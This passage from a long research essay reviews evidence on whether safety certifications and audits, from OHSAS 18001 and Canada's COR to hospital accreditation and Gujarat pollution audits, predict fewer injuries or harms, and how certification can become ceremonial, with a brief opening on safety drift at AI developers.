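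Barkett and colleagues apply this to AI developers, arguing that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. They recommend that each new generation of models have its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last one, and that safety staff report to people who are not under pressure to release models. The argument for drift at AI companies is plausible, but it rests heavily on analogy and on signs such as the public departures of safety researchers. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases for the quality of the records, and they acknowledge that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Estimating how often drift ends in failure would require data on organisations that had no disaster, and those organisations rarely open their records.

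## Outcomes at certified and uncertified organisations

Injury records partly fill this gap. Even employers that never have a disaster record injuries, and regulators and workers' compensation insurers collect the figures. Researchers can therefore link the records to lists of certified workplaces and compare thousands of organisations. Much of this research concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard from 1999 that ISO 45001 has since replaced.

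### The 20% figure

Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that OHSAS 18001 certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. They linked certification records for 1995 to 2016 with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual establishments. Certifiers often claim that certification cuts injuries by 20%, a figure they quote correctly from this study.

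The researchers also found that the standard attracted establishments that already had fewer cases than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), a certifier's account of the research, reports that each additional case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting a certified system in the next two years, and each case that kept someone off work was associated with 36% lower odds.

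To estimate the treatment effect, the researchers had to remove this head start. They used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified establishment with an uncertified one that, judging by its recorded characteristics, was about equally likely to seek a certificate. They then compared how the two groups' cases changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. For injury rates, the calculation is

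rate ratio = (certified rate after / certified rate before) / (matched rate after / matched rate before)

Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 4 to 3 at certified factories and from 4 to 3.75 at matched uncertified ones. The certified factories' rate is 0.75 of its earlier level, and the matched factories' rate is 0.94. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.80, a 20% reduction relative to the matched factories. A before-and-after comparison of the certified factories alone would give a 25% reduction.

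The main threat to this estimate is another change at the certified factories around the time of certification. For example, a new plant manager who cares about safety might replace the old machines and also apply for a certificate. Matching factories on earlier injury records wouldn't account for this change, so the certificate's estimated effect would include any effect of the new machines.

The certifiers also had an interest in the result. According to Bureau Veritas, their trade association supplied the certification data, though the injury figures came from a government survey. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* says the study included roughly 300 certified establishments and claims that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit. Viswanathan and colleagues are more careful, calling their results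 promising evidence about ISO 45001. They had records from only some certification bodies, so they probably counted some certified establishments as uncertified, which would make their estimate too small.

A 20% difference in averages still leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. Suppose uncertified sites average 2 injuries a year and certified ones 1.6, and the true rates within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a buyer compared one random site from each group and chose the certified one, they would pick the more dangerous site about 29% of the time.

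### A head start in Denmark

In Denmark, certified workplaces were also safer than others, but they did not become safer after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, from 2010 to 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than that of the matched workplaces (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, it was 15% lower (0.85, 0.75 to 0.97). The researchers also found no fall in the adopters' relative rate of all reportable accidents.

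Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may choose to get certified, or workplaces may improve while preparing for the audit. The timing favours the first explanation. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports that it usually takes 6 to 18 months to put a management standard into practice before certification. If that holds in Denmark, most of these workplaces had not begun preparing when the researchers first measured the gap.

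The Danish result doesn't rule out a moderate effect from certification, though. Assuming the two rate ratios are independent estimates, the 95% interval for the change between them runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 18%. Severe accidents are rare, so even 805 certified workplaces have few of them. Danish law also requires employers to write risk assessments, so a certificate may add less there than in the United States.

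Certified Danish workplaces seem to put more effort into safety than uncertified ones. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 workplaces and found this difference in both systematic processes and the content of safety work. But the survey compared different workplaces, so the certified ones may already have been making more effort before certification.

The American and Danish studies agree that the certificate predicts a lower accident risk, but they disagree about whether certification itself reduces that risk.

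### Violations, deaths and small numbers

Lo and colleagues studied 211 publicly listed American manufacturers and concluded that certification improved safety. They measured violations of safety regulations per 10,000 employees, using US Department of Labor records, not injuries. They chose control firms of similar size, industry and profitability rather than similar past safety, because they lacked the resources to collect safety data for every listed firm.

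Two years before certification, the certified firms had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. The profitable control firms had a similar record to the certified firms then, which suggests that much of the advantage over the industry was associated with being a successful company. By the year of certification, the certified firms' record had improved significantly relative to that of the controls.

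At a rate of 0.089, a firm with 10,000 employees would have one violation about every 11 years, so the result depends on very few events. The number of violations also depends on how often inspectors visit. Lo and colleagues date each firm's certification from its first certificate, which may cover a single plant, but count violations across the whole firm. They are too confident that their tests leave the sample "free from endogeneity issues", meaning that nothing else explains both the certificate and the improvement. They checked that the two groups were not already diverging in the year before the study period, but a firm could have decided to improve safety and get certified at the same time.

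*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified and three uncertified companies from 1999 to 2009. It found no clear effect, but with so few companies, this doesn't show that certification had none. At one certified company, annual injuries fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, while rates at the other two certified companies barely changed. But the first company's rate had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the two years before the year of certification, so some of the improvement could be the continuation of an existing trend.

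Ghahramani and Summala found no significant effect across all six companies. Their 95% interval for the ratio of pre-certification to post-certification injury rates is about 0.15 to 4.7. Certification could therefore have cut injuries by three-quarters or multiplied them several times, and six companies were too few to tell which. They also suspect that some departments failed to report injuries, perhaps deliberately after certification.

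*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 counted as certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 at the others, and 0.8 serious accidents, against 1.3. They had more deaths, 0.59 against 0.05, and only this difference was statistically significant.

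Part of the explanation is that certification was more common in dangerous sectors. Across 51 subsectors, the share of certified firms correlated at about 0.62 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents. Within construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. Pooling all the sectors hid most of that difference. However, the certified construction firms were also larger, and larger firms tended to have lower accident rates, so size may explain some of the difference.

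The figure for deaths is less alarming than it looks, because it is an average of the firms' individual rates and one death at a very small firm can raise it substantially. One death at a firm with two employees is a rate of 500 per 1,000, which would raise the average for the 1,898 certified firms by 0.26, about half of the gap between the groups. More than a quarter of the firms in the survey had fewer than ten employees.

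A bigger problem is that the survey probably counted many uncertified firms as certified. It oversampled large firms, but even if all the certified firms were among the largest it sampled, its numbers would imply about 34,000 certified firms in Spain. Lo and colleagues put the worldwide total of OHSAS 18001 certificates in 2009 at 56,251. Many of the managers interviewed probably had some sort of safety management system and reported it as a certificate. If so, the study provides little evidence for or against certification.

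### Canada's graded audits

The largest studies concern a Canadian scheme, the Certificate of Recognition (COR), which provinces award to employers who score at least 80% on an audit of their safety management. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones from 2000 to 2015. Injuries that kept someone off work fell 14% more at the certified firms (rate ratio 0.86, interval 0.83 to 0.88).

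Disabling injuries, which also include those where the worker stayed on with modified duties, fell only 3% more at certified firms. Suppose an uncertified firm has 100 disabling injuries, half of which keep someone off work. A certified firm would then have 97, of which 43 keep someone off work, so its injuries with modified duties would rise from 50 to 54. Over half of the apparent fall in lost-time injuries would come from injured workers being given modified duties instead of time off.

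An earlier report on the Alberta scheme, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), gives the same explanation for some of the reduction. Employers also have a financial reason to bring injured workers back quickly, because certified firms in Alberta can get up to 20% off their workers' compensation premiums if they cut the cost of claims below a target. Light duties can be good for an injured worker, but they don't make the workplace safer.

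The pattern is similar in Ontario. In *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) matched 346 certified firms with 310 others. They reported that lost-time injuries fell 28% more at the certified firms, while injuries without lost time fell no more than at the others. A separate category of high-impact injuries fell 20% more. If that category reflects injury severity rather than time off work, relabelling can't fully explain the difference.

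In Ontario, COR had no effect outside construction, and the researchers warn that even the construction result may reflect unmeasured selection. Another Ontario programme pays firms for progress on safety management without requiring them to finish. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) found reductions at manufacturers in that programme but none at construction companies, almost the reverse of the COR pattern. In Alberta, the reduction under COR was largest in manufacturing. Because these results are so inconsistent, it would be unwise to choose suppliers based on the sector in which a certificate worked in one province.

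Audit scores may be a more useful indicator of safety than certificates. McLeod and colleagues found that among certified firms in Alberta, injury rates rose as audit scores fell. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) describes a similar result among builders in British Columbia, where firms that scored 96% or more had clearly lower injury rates than those that only just passed. Most of the difference came from six of the audit's 14 elements, especially incident investigation and hazard assessment and control. Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’* lists the other four as training and communication, inspections, emergency preparedness, and records and statistics.

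A client who knows only that two builders are certified can't tell that one scored 80 and the other 98, although the auditor already has both scores.

Alberta's version for employers with up to ten workers had little or no effect, and scores under it were not associated with injuries either. Most of the small employers' scores were close to 100%, so they varied too little to predict injuries. McLeod and colleagues suggest that an audit's validity depends on its type and on who carries it out.

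They are also cautious about the main result, because certification may only have been a marker for good practices that a firm already had and that went on to reduce its injuries. This is the same problem as in the example of the safety-minded plant manager. Having 14,377 certified firms in the sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't solve this problem, since certified and uncertified firms may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

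### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care in 1988 (Haight, Yorio and colleagues, 2014, *Safety Management Systems*). Members pledged to follow codes on matters such as pollution and process safety. For more than a decade after its launch, the programme did not require outside certification, which makes it a useful contrast with OHSAS 18001 and COR.

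King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They argued that without explicit penalties, a company could join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

Two later studies by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger covered 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods meant to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds.

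Both results could be right. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and makes the news, so managers have their own reasons to follow a code on process safety. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never connect an illness to a particular plant. One or both estimates could also be wrong, because the methods for removing selection effects rest on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data. Still, the programme looks bad on pollution and good on accidents, so a study of only one of these outcomes would have given an incomplete picture of it.

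The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. None of these three studies covers that period, so they test a pledge rather than an audited standard.

### Hospitals

Hospital accreditation involves a much more detailed examination than most management system certificates, and deaths are hard to record as something else, yet death rates at accredited and other hospitals differ only slightly. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited American hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies had inspected instead. Among older patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. That difference was not statistically significant under the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. Among surgical patients,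 the death rate was 2.4% in both groups.

The study compares accreditation with state inspection. American hospitals need one or the other to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, so the comparison can't show what would happen at a hospital that nobody inspected. It shows that choosing an accredited hospital over a state-inspected one makes little difference to a patient, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of abolishing inspections.

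The choice of accreditor seems to matter even less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the best-known American accreditor, with those accredited by DNV. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one such difference.

The wider literature is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found positive effects, five found none, and no study found an overall negative effect. Counting studies this way gives weak and strong ones equal weight, and the favourable results on deaths came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's.

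The Danish research resembles the work on COR audit scores. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that patients at Danish hospitals that complied closely with the accreditation standards were less likely to die within 30 days than those at hospitals that complied poorly, after adjustment for patient and hospital characteristics. Acute readmission rates did not differ. Both groups of hospitals had gone through the same accreditation programme, so the lower mortality was associated with how well hospitals complied, not with whether they took part.

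Accreditation could also improve how hospitals work without saving enough lives for a study to detect. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* linked accreditation with lower mortality in South Korea, and it cites research in which measures of the care process for stroke, heart failure and several other conditions improved after accreditation. Such improvements are worthwhile if the process matters to patients, but a hospital that knows which processes the accreditor examines will work on those first.

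### Admission on past results

The American workplace regulator OSHA considers outcomes when it admits sites to its recognition scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). To join at the highest level, a site needs injury rates below its industry's average, and OSHA staff visit it before admission. Members are exempt from routine inspections.

Members' low injury rates are weak evidence that the scheme works, since a low rate was a condition of entry. They do help somewhat in predicting members' future rates. Suppose sites average 2 injuries a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in their true rates, and a scheme admits a site that has had no injuries for three years. Three years of counts have a reliability of about 0.27, so the site's expected rate is 2 − 0.27 × 2, or about 1.5 injuries a year, which is below average but far from zero.

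The site will therefore probably look worse after it joins, even if nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean, and it can mislead people. Comparing members with non-members would make the scheme look effective, while comparing members before and after they join would make it look harmful.

In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified sites took part. Some sites had stayed in the scheme after fatal accidents, with no record that OSHA had properly reviewed whether they should. The GAO also criticised OSHA for not properly assessing the scheme's effects. A strict entry rule loses value over time if nobody rechecks the sites, because their managers, machines and workforce can change after the visit.

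### Privacy seals and security certificates

Edelman's comparison of websites found that those with TRUSTe's privacy seal tended to be less trustworthy than those without it. The comparison had an advantage over most of these studies because its outcome data came from automated tests, which covered both groups in the same way and did not depend on sites reporting their own problems. It does not show whether the seal changed any site's behaviour, but it is one of the cleanest results available on whether a credential predicts outcomes.

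Security credentials are harder to judge. ISO 27001 is a management system standard for information security, and a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. Research on ISO 27001 seems to have focused on business results such as profit, and no study as solid as the Alberta one has tested whether certified companies have fewer data breaches.

Such a study would have to account for differences in monitoring and in exposure to attack. As with near misses, certified companies with better monitoring could report more breaches even if they had fewer. Companies that hold valuable data attract more attackers and also have more customers who demand certificates. A fair comparison would therefore need the number of attempted intrusions, which outsiders rarely have. A security certificate may well predict fewer breaches, but until someone does such a study, that claim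 rests on plausibility rather than outcome data.

### Why some credentials predict better than others

The table gives the main comparisons. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer injuries at the certified organisations.

| Scheme and study | Organisations compared | Outcome | Result | Main threat to the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, US: Viswanathan and colleagues | About 300 certified establishments and matched ones | Injury and illness cases | 20% reduction | Other safety changes at the same time |
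| OHSAS 18001, US: Lo and colleagues | 211 listed manufacturers and control firms | Safety violations | Improved before certification | Few violations; no matching on safety |
| OHSAS 18001, Denmark: Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 adopters, 12,297 others | Severe accidents | Ratio 0.86 before, 0.85 after | Too few accidents to exclude a moderate effect |
| OHSAS 18001, Spain: Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | 1,898 certified firms, 3,249 others | Accidents and deaths | Weak link; more deaths if certified | Doubtful certification data |
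| OHSAS 18001, Iran: Ghahramani and Summala | Three certified companies, three others | Lost-time injuries | No clear effect | Tiny sample |
| COR, Alberta: McLeod and Macpherson | 14,377 certified firms, 11,338 others | Lost-time injuries | Ratio 0.86 | Light duties; unrecorded differences |
| COR, Ontario: Macpherson and McLeod | 346 certified firms, 310 others | Lost-time injuries | Ratio 0.72 | Selection in construction |
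| Responsible Care: Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Members' plants and others | Toxic pollution; accidents | Pollution up 16%; accidents down by over two-thirds | Assumptions about why firms joined |
| US accreditation: Lam and colleagues | About 3,300 accredited hospitals, 1,100 others | Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% against 10.6% | The others had state inspections |
| TRUSTe: Edelman | Sites with and without the seal | Junk mail, spyware | 5.4% untrustworthy against 2.5% | Tests went beyond the seal's rules |

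OHSAS 18001 and COR require an outsider to examine the organisation before certification, and they have the best evidence of predicting fewer injuries. The exception is Alberta's certificate for small employers, where most scores are close to 100%. Results from British Columbia and Danish hospitals suggest that publishing grades would make many credentials more useful without changing their standards.

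The case for expulsion comes mainly from schemes that lacked it or rarely used it, such as early Responsible Care and TRUSTe. Expulsion makes sense in theory, since a member who can't lose the credential has less reason to keep up the work that earned it. But those schemes also had weak checks on entry, so the studies can't separate the effect of rarely or never expelling members from the effect of admitting almost anyone.

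How closely a standard matches the outcome being measured probably matters as much as how strict the scheme is. OHSAS 18001 and COR are about injuries at work, and researchers judged them mostly by those injuries. TRUSTe's rules barely covered the volume of email a site could send, which was much of what Edelman's data measured. Even a standard for something else can have some effect. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2008) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and, according to Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, found a slight fall in injury rates among those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. Orderly processes may prevent a few accidents, or well-run companies may be more likely to adopt ISO 9001. Either way, the fall is too slight to be a good reason for buying from a company whose certificate covers something else.

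These explanations don't fit every case. OHSAS 18001 had the same requirements in the United States and Denmark, but only the American researchers found an improvement after certification. The largest estimated reduction in accidents in the table was for Responsible Care, which at the time required no outside audit and had few other requirements that could have excluded a careless company.

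## How certification becomes ceremonial

The same standard has different results in different places, possibly because certified organisations follow it to different degrees. Sociologists had a theory about this two decades before OHSAS 18001 existed.

### Approved structures and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, separate an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, programmes and written policies) from the work people do each day. They argue that organisations adopt the structures their society considers proper, which brings them legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures improve the work. The usual explanation had been that formal structure helps people coordinate complicated work. An organisation with the accepted structures also looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence. For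 example, as safety and pollution became public issues, organisations added safety and environmental programmes and the professions that went with them.

The approved structures often fit the work badly, because they are general and each job has its own conditions. An organisation that openly rejected them, or admitted that they don't work, would lose the legitimacy they bring. Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling lets it keep the structures while doing its daily work differently. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. They also keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ritual, because it could expose the difference between the structures and the work.

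Outsiders often help keep certification ceremonial. A purchasing manager who asks a supplier for a certificate can show that she took care if something later goes wrong, whereas a factory visit might reveal a problem that she would have to deal with. A credential can therefore stay in demand even if it provides little information.

Decoupling does not require fraud. According to Meyer and Rowan, decoupled organisations rely on the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith, and committed staff often make things work informally when the official rules do not help. A decoupled company's employees may sincerely believe in its safety system, so an outsider can't detect decoupling by judging whether they seem honest.

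The theory predicts more decoupling where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with school leavers, whose education is much harder to discredit. Safety is probably closer to education, since a year without an accident is weak evidence of safety. But their paper illustrates its propositions without testing them, and supporting examples are easy to find because almost every organisation breaks some of its own rules.

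### Policy without practice, practice without results

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A factory has a policy–practice gap if its manual tells workers to cut the power before they clear a jammed machine and nobody does. The assembly line in OSHA's guide had a means–ends gap because its workers met the clean-up target but people kept tripping.

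An auditor who watches people work can find the policy–practice gap at the factory, where people don't follow the written rule. On the assembly line, the same auditor would see everyone following the rule and could miss that it doesn't achieve its purpose, which is a means–ends gap. Stricter audits should therefore narrow policy–practice gaps, but they could leave means–ends gaps unchanged, or widen them if people spend more time on activities that don't help.

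Bromley and Powell consider means–ends gaps to be the more prevalent and consequential form. They argue that when it is unclear how activities lead to results, monitoring those activities makes organisations more complex, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their main goals. According to *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), researchers who have established that companies carry out their corporate social responsibility programmes still need to find out what those programmes do for society and the environment.

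The two gaps multiply. If a safety practice cuts injuries by 30% at firms that follow it, and 60% of certified firms do, the average reduction among certified firms is 18%. The average is the same if all of them follow a practice that cuts injuries by 18%. A buyer would learn a lot from an unannounced visit in the first case and almost nothing in the second, but researchers can't distinguish the two cases by only comparing certified firms with uncertified ones.

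### Inside certified plants

To separate them, researchers have to look inside certified organisations. Much of this work concerns ISO 14001, ISO's standard for environmental management systems. The Canadian researcher Olivier Boiral interviewed people at certified plants and described much of what he found as ceremony, because documents and audits suggested conformity while daily practice lagged behind. Interviews can show how this happens, but a small group of plants is too limited a sample to establish how common it is.

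Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that, among certified facilities, those that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study set in Greece during its economic crisis, cites their work to explain why certification does not always improve environmental performance. The thorough facilities might have polluted less anyway, but a buyer still cannot distinguish them from the others by the certificate alone, because both groups hold the same one.

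A gap between policy and practice can emerge without managers planning it. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. In the study, companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. For example, headquarters might sincerely adopt a policy but let each site interpret it, and the sites might end up doing quite different things.

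The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work" from the "safety of work". Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings, forms and risk assessments, while the safety of work is whether the operational work itself hurts anyone. The distinction applies even to companies whose practice matches their policy. Some safety work exists largely to show regulators, customers or senior managers that the organisation is safe. That can be useful, since a company that can't reassure its customers may not get to operate. But hours spent on it are weak evidence about the safety of work, because a safety manager can spend a month preparing for an audit without making the machines any less dangerous.

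### The Gujarat auditors

Pollution audits allow a more direct test of whether auditing is ceremonial, because a second person can repeat the auditor's measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat, India, in collaboration with the state's pollution regulator.

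Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification.

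Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements.

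The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed scheme, and the other 240 continued as before.

| | Existing scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None, except for research in the final season | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
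| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Under the existing scheme, auditors reported that 73% of plants had airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and that only 7% exceeded it. The repeat measurements put 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. This difference is evidence that auditors were making up numbers. The clustering alone could have come from plants cleaning up just enough to comply, but then the repeat measurements should have clustered in the same place.

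Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat measurements were within the limits, but the share the auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both schemes at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the reformed scheme, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

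These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative an auditor's report was, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant. Under the existing scheme, 56 of every 85 readings reported as compliant really were, or about 66%, compared with 56% of all readings. Under the reformed scheme, about 92% of readings reported as compliant really were. Before the reform, a compliant reading was about 1.5 times as likely as a non-compliant one to be reported as compliant. After it, a compliant reading was about 7 times as likely. The standard had not changed, and many of the auditors were the same.

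Plants in the reformed scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit.

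Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The owner of a plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had consequences.

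The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to believe the high readings were genuine. They also introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment or central payment would work alone. They suspect neither would, since a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor whom nobody checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Even under the reform, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

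The test also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements could eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

The result may not hold as well for safety certificates. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with the auditor's, but an auditor of a management system must judge whether a company has an adequate process for identifying hazards, and two honest auditors could disagree. Repeat audits would still catch an auditor who had never visited the site, but they would be worse at catching one who was merely lenient. The Gujarat regulator could also disconnect a plant's electricity, whereas the usual penalty for failing a voluntary audit is not getting the certificate.

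### How a certificate stops separating firms

Some of the pressures on auditors in Gujarat probably also apply to voluntary certificates. Suppose large buyers begin to ask suppliers for a safety certificate. At first, most holders are careful firms, so the certificate is informative. Once contracts depend on it, careless firms want one too and look for the cheapest way to pass, such as buying a consultant's ready-made manual.

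The firms also choose their auditors. An auditor who spends four days watching people work has to charge more than one who spends a day reading files, and is more likely to find something wrong, but customers see the same certificate either way. Even a careful firm therefore has little reason to pay for the longer audit. Strict auditors lose business to lenient ones, much as owners of good cars withdraw from the used-car market Akerlof described. In Gujarat, the going price for an audit had fallen below the cost of doing one. Reputation partly counters this, and Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even there.

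Auditors with little time rely on evidence they can check quickly. It takes a minute to look at a signed training record and perhaps an hour to find out whether the worker who signed it can safely isolate a machine. Firms learn which records auditors ask for and assign people to produce them. Eventually, as Goodhart's law would predict, careful and careless firms have similar files and the same certificate. The certificate's likelihood ratio then approaches 1, meaning that it provides almost no evidence of which firms are careful.

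Buyers may be slow to notice that a certification has become ceremonial, and those who mainly want to show that they took care may not mind. In Edelman's comparison, websites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without it.

The experiment supports the part of this account about auditors, but the rest relies more on theory and interviews. The injury studies suggest that workplace safety certificates have not become entirely ceremonial. Viswanathan and colleagues found that injuries fell after OHSAS 18001 certification, which would be hard to explain if every certificate had been ceremonial. Alberta's certificate for small employers looks closer to being purely ceremonial.

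### When ceremony becomes practice

Ceremonial adoption can also be a first step towards real change. A company that hires a safety manager only to satisfy an auditor now employs someone trained to care about hazards, who has a reason to make the job matter. The sociologist András Tilcsik described something similar at a government agency in a post-communist country. Officials at first kept a new budgeting system largely separate from their real decisions, but the agency later used it in earnest as its staff and their beliefs changed.

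A formal commitment also gives people something to invoke. A worker who refuses a dangerous job is in a stronger position if the company's own manual allows anyone to stop work, and a journalist can report that a company broke its policy only if the company has one. In Gujarat, industry used this kind of argument when it asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports. It lost, but it could bring the case because the scheme existed on paper.

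Gujarat also supports the hopeful view because the ceremonial scheme made reform easier. It had left pollution limits, a report format and a profession of auditors in place, so the reformers did not need to create them. But the scheme had run for about 13 years before the experiment without becoming reliable by itself. It improved when the reformers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

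Crilly and colleagues distinguish deliberate gaps from emergent ones, and the difference probably affects how a company responds when an auditor finds one. A company whose sites have gradually diverged may welcome the finding, while one that planned the gap will look for a different auditor.

Researchers could test whether a ceremonial certificate is starting to change what firms do by making unannounced visits to the same certified firms over several years. If it is, the visits should find more of the required work over time, and their findings should move closer to those of scheduled audits. If it isn't, many training records and inspections should be dated in the weeks before an audit. The researchers would have to keep visiting firms that gave up their certificates, because losing the least committed firms from the sample would raise the average even if no firm had changed.

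If many firms score just above the pass mark and almost none just below it, auditors may be rounding up. But firms may also be doing just enough to pass, so someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits to find out, as the engineering colleges did with the pollution readings. If auditors that fail more applicants steadily lose clients, the certificate is probably getting weaker, whatever the standard requires.

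Inside a firm, the strongest evidence would be cases in which someone had to give something up to follow the standard. Researchers could count how often staff cited it to stop a job or delay a delivery, and check whether managers backed them. A firm with thousands of completed forms and no such case in five years may do unusually safe work, but more likely nobody uses the standard to make decisions.

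All of these observations test whether a firm follows its own policies. A firm could do well on all of them, with surprise visits finding exactly what its manual describes, and still have as many injuries as before. Only independent outcome data, such as injury claims collected by an insurer, would show that injuries had not fallen.

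## Staffing levels and outcomes outside AI

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether staffing predicts harm, because they record both nurse staffing and patient deaths. Researchers usually measure patients per nurse, so a lower number means better staffing.

### Patients per nurse

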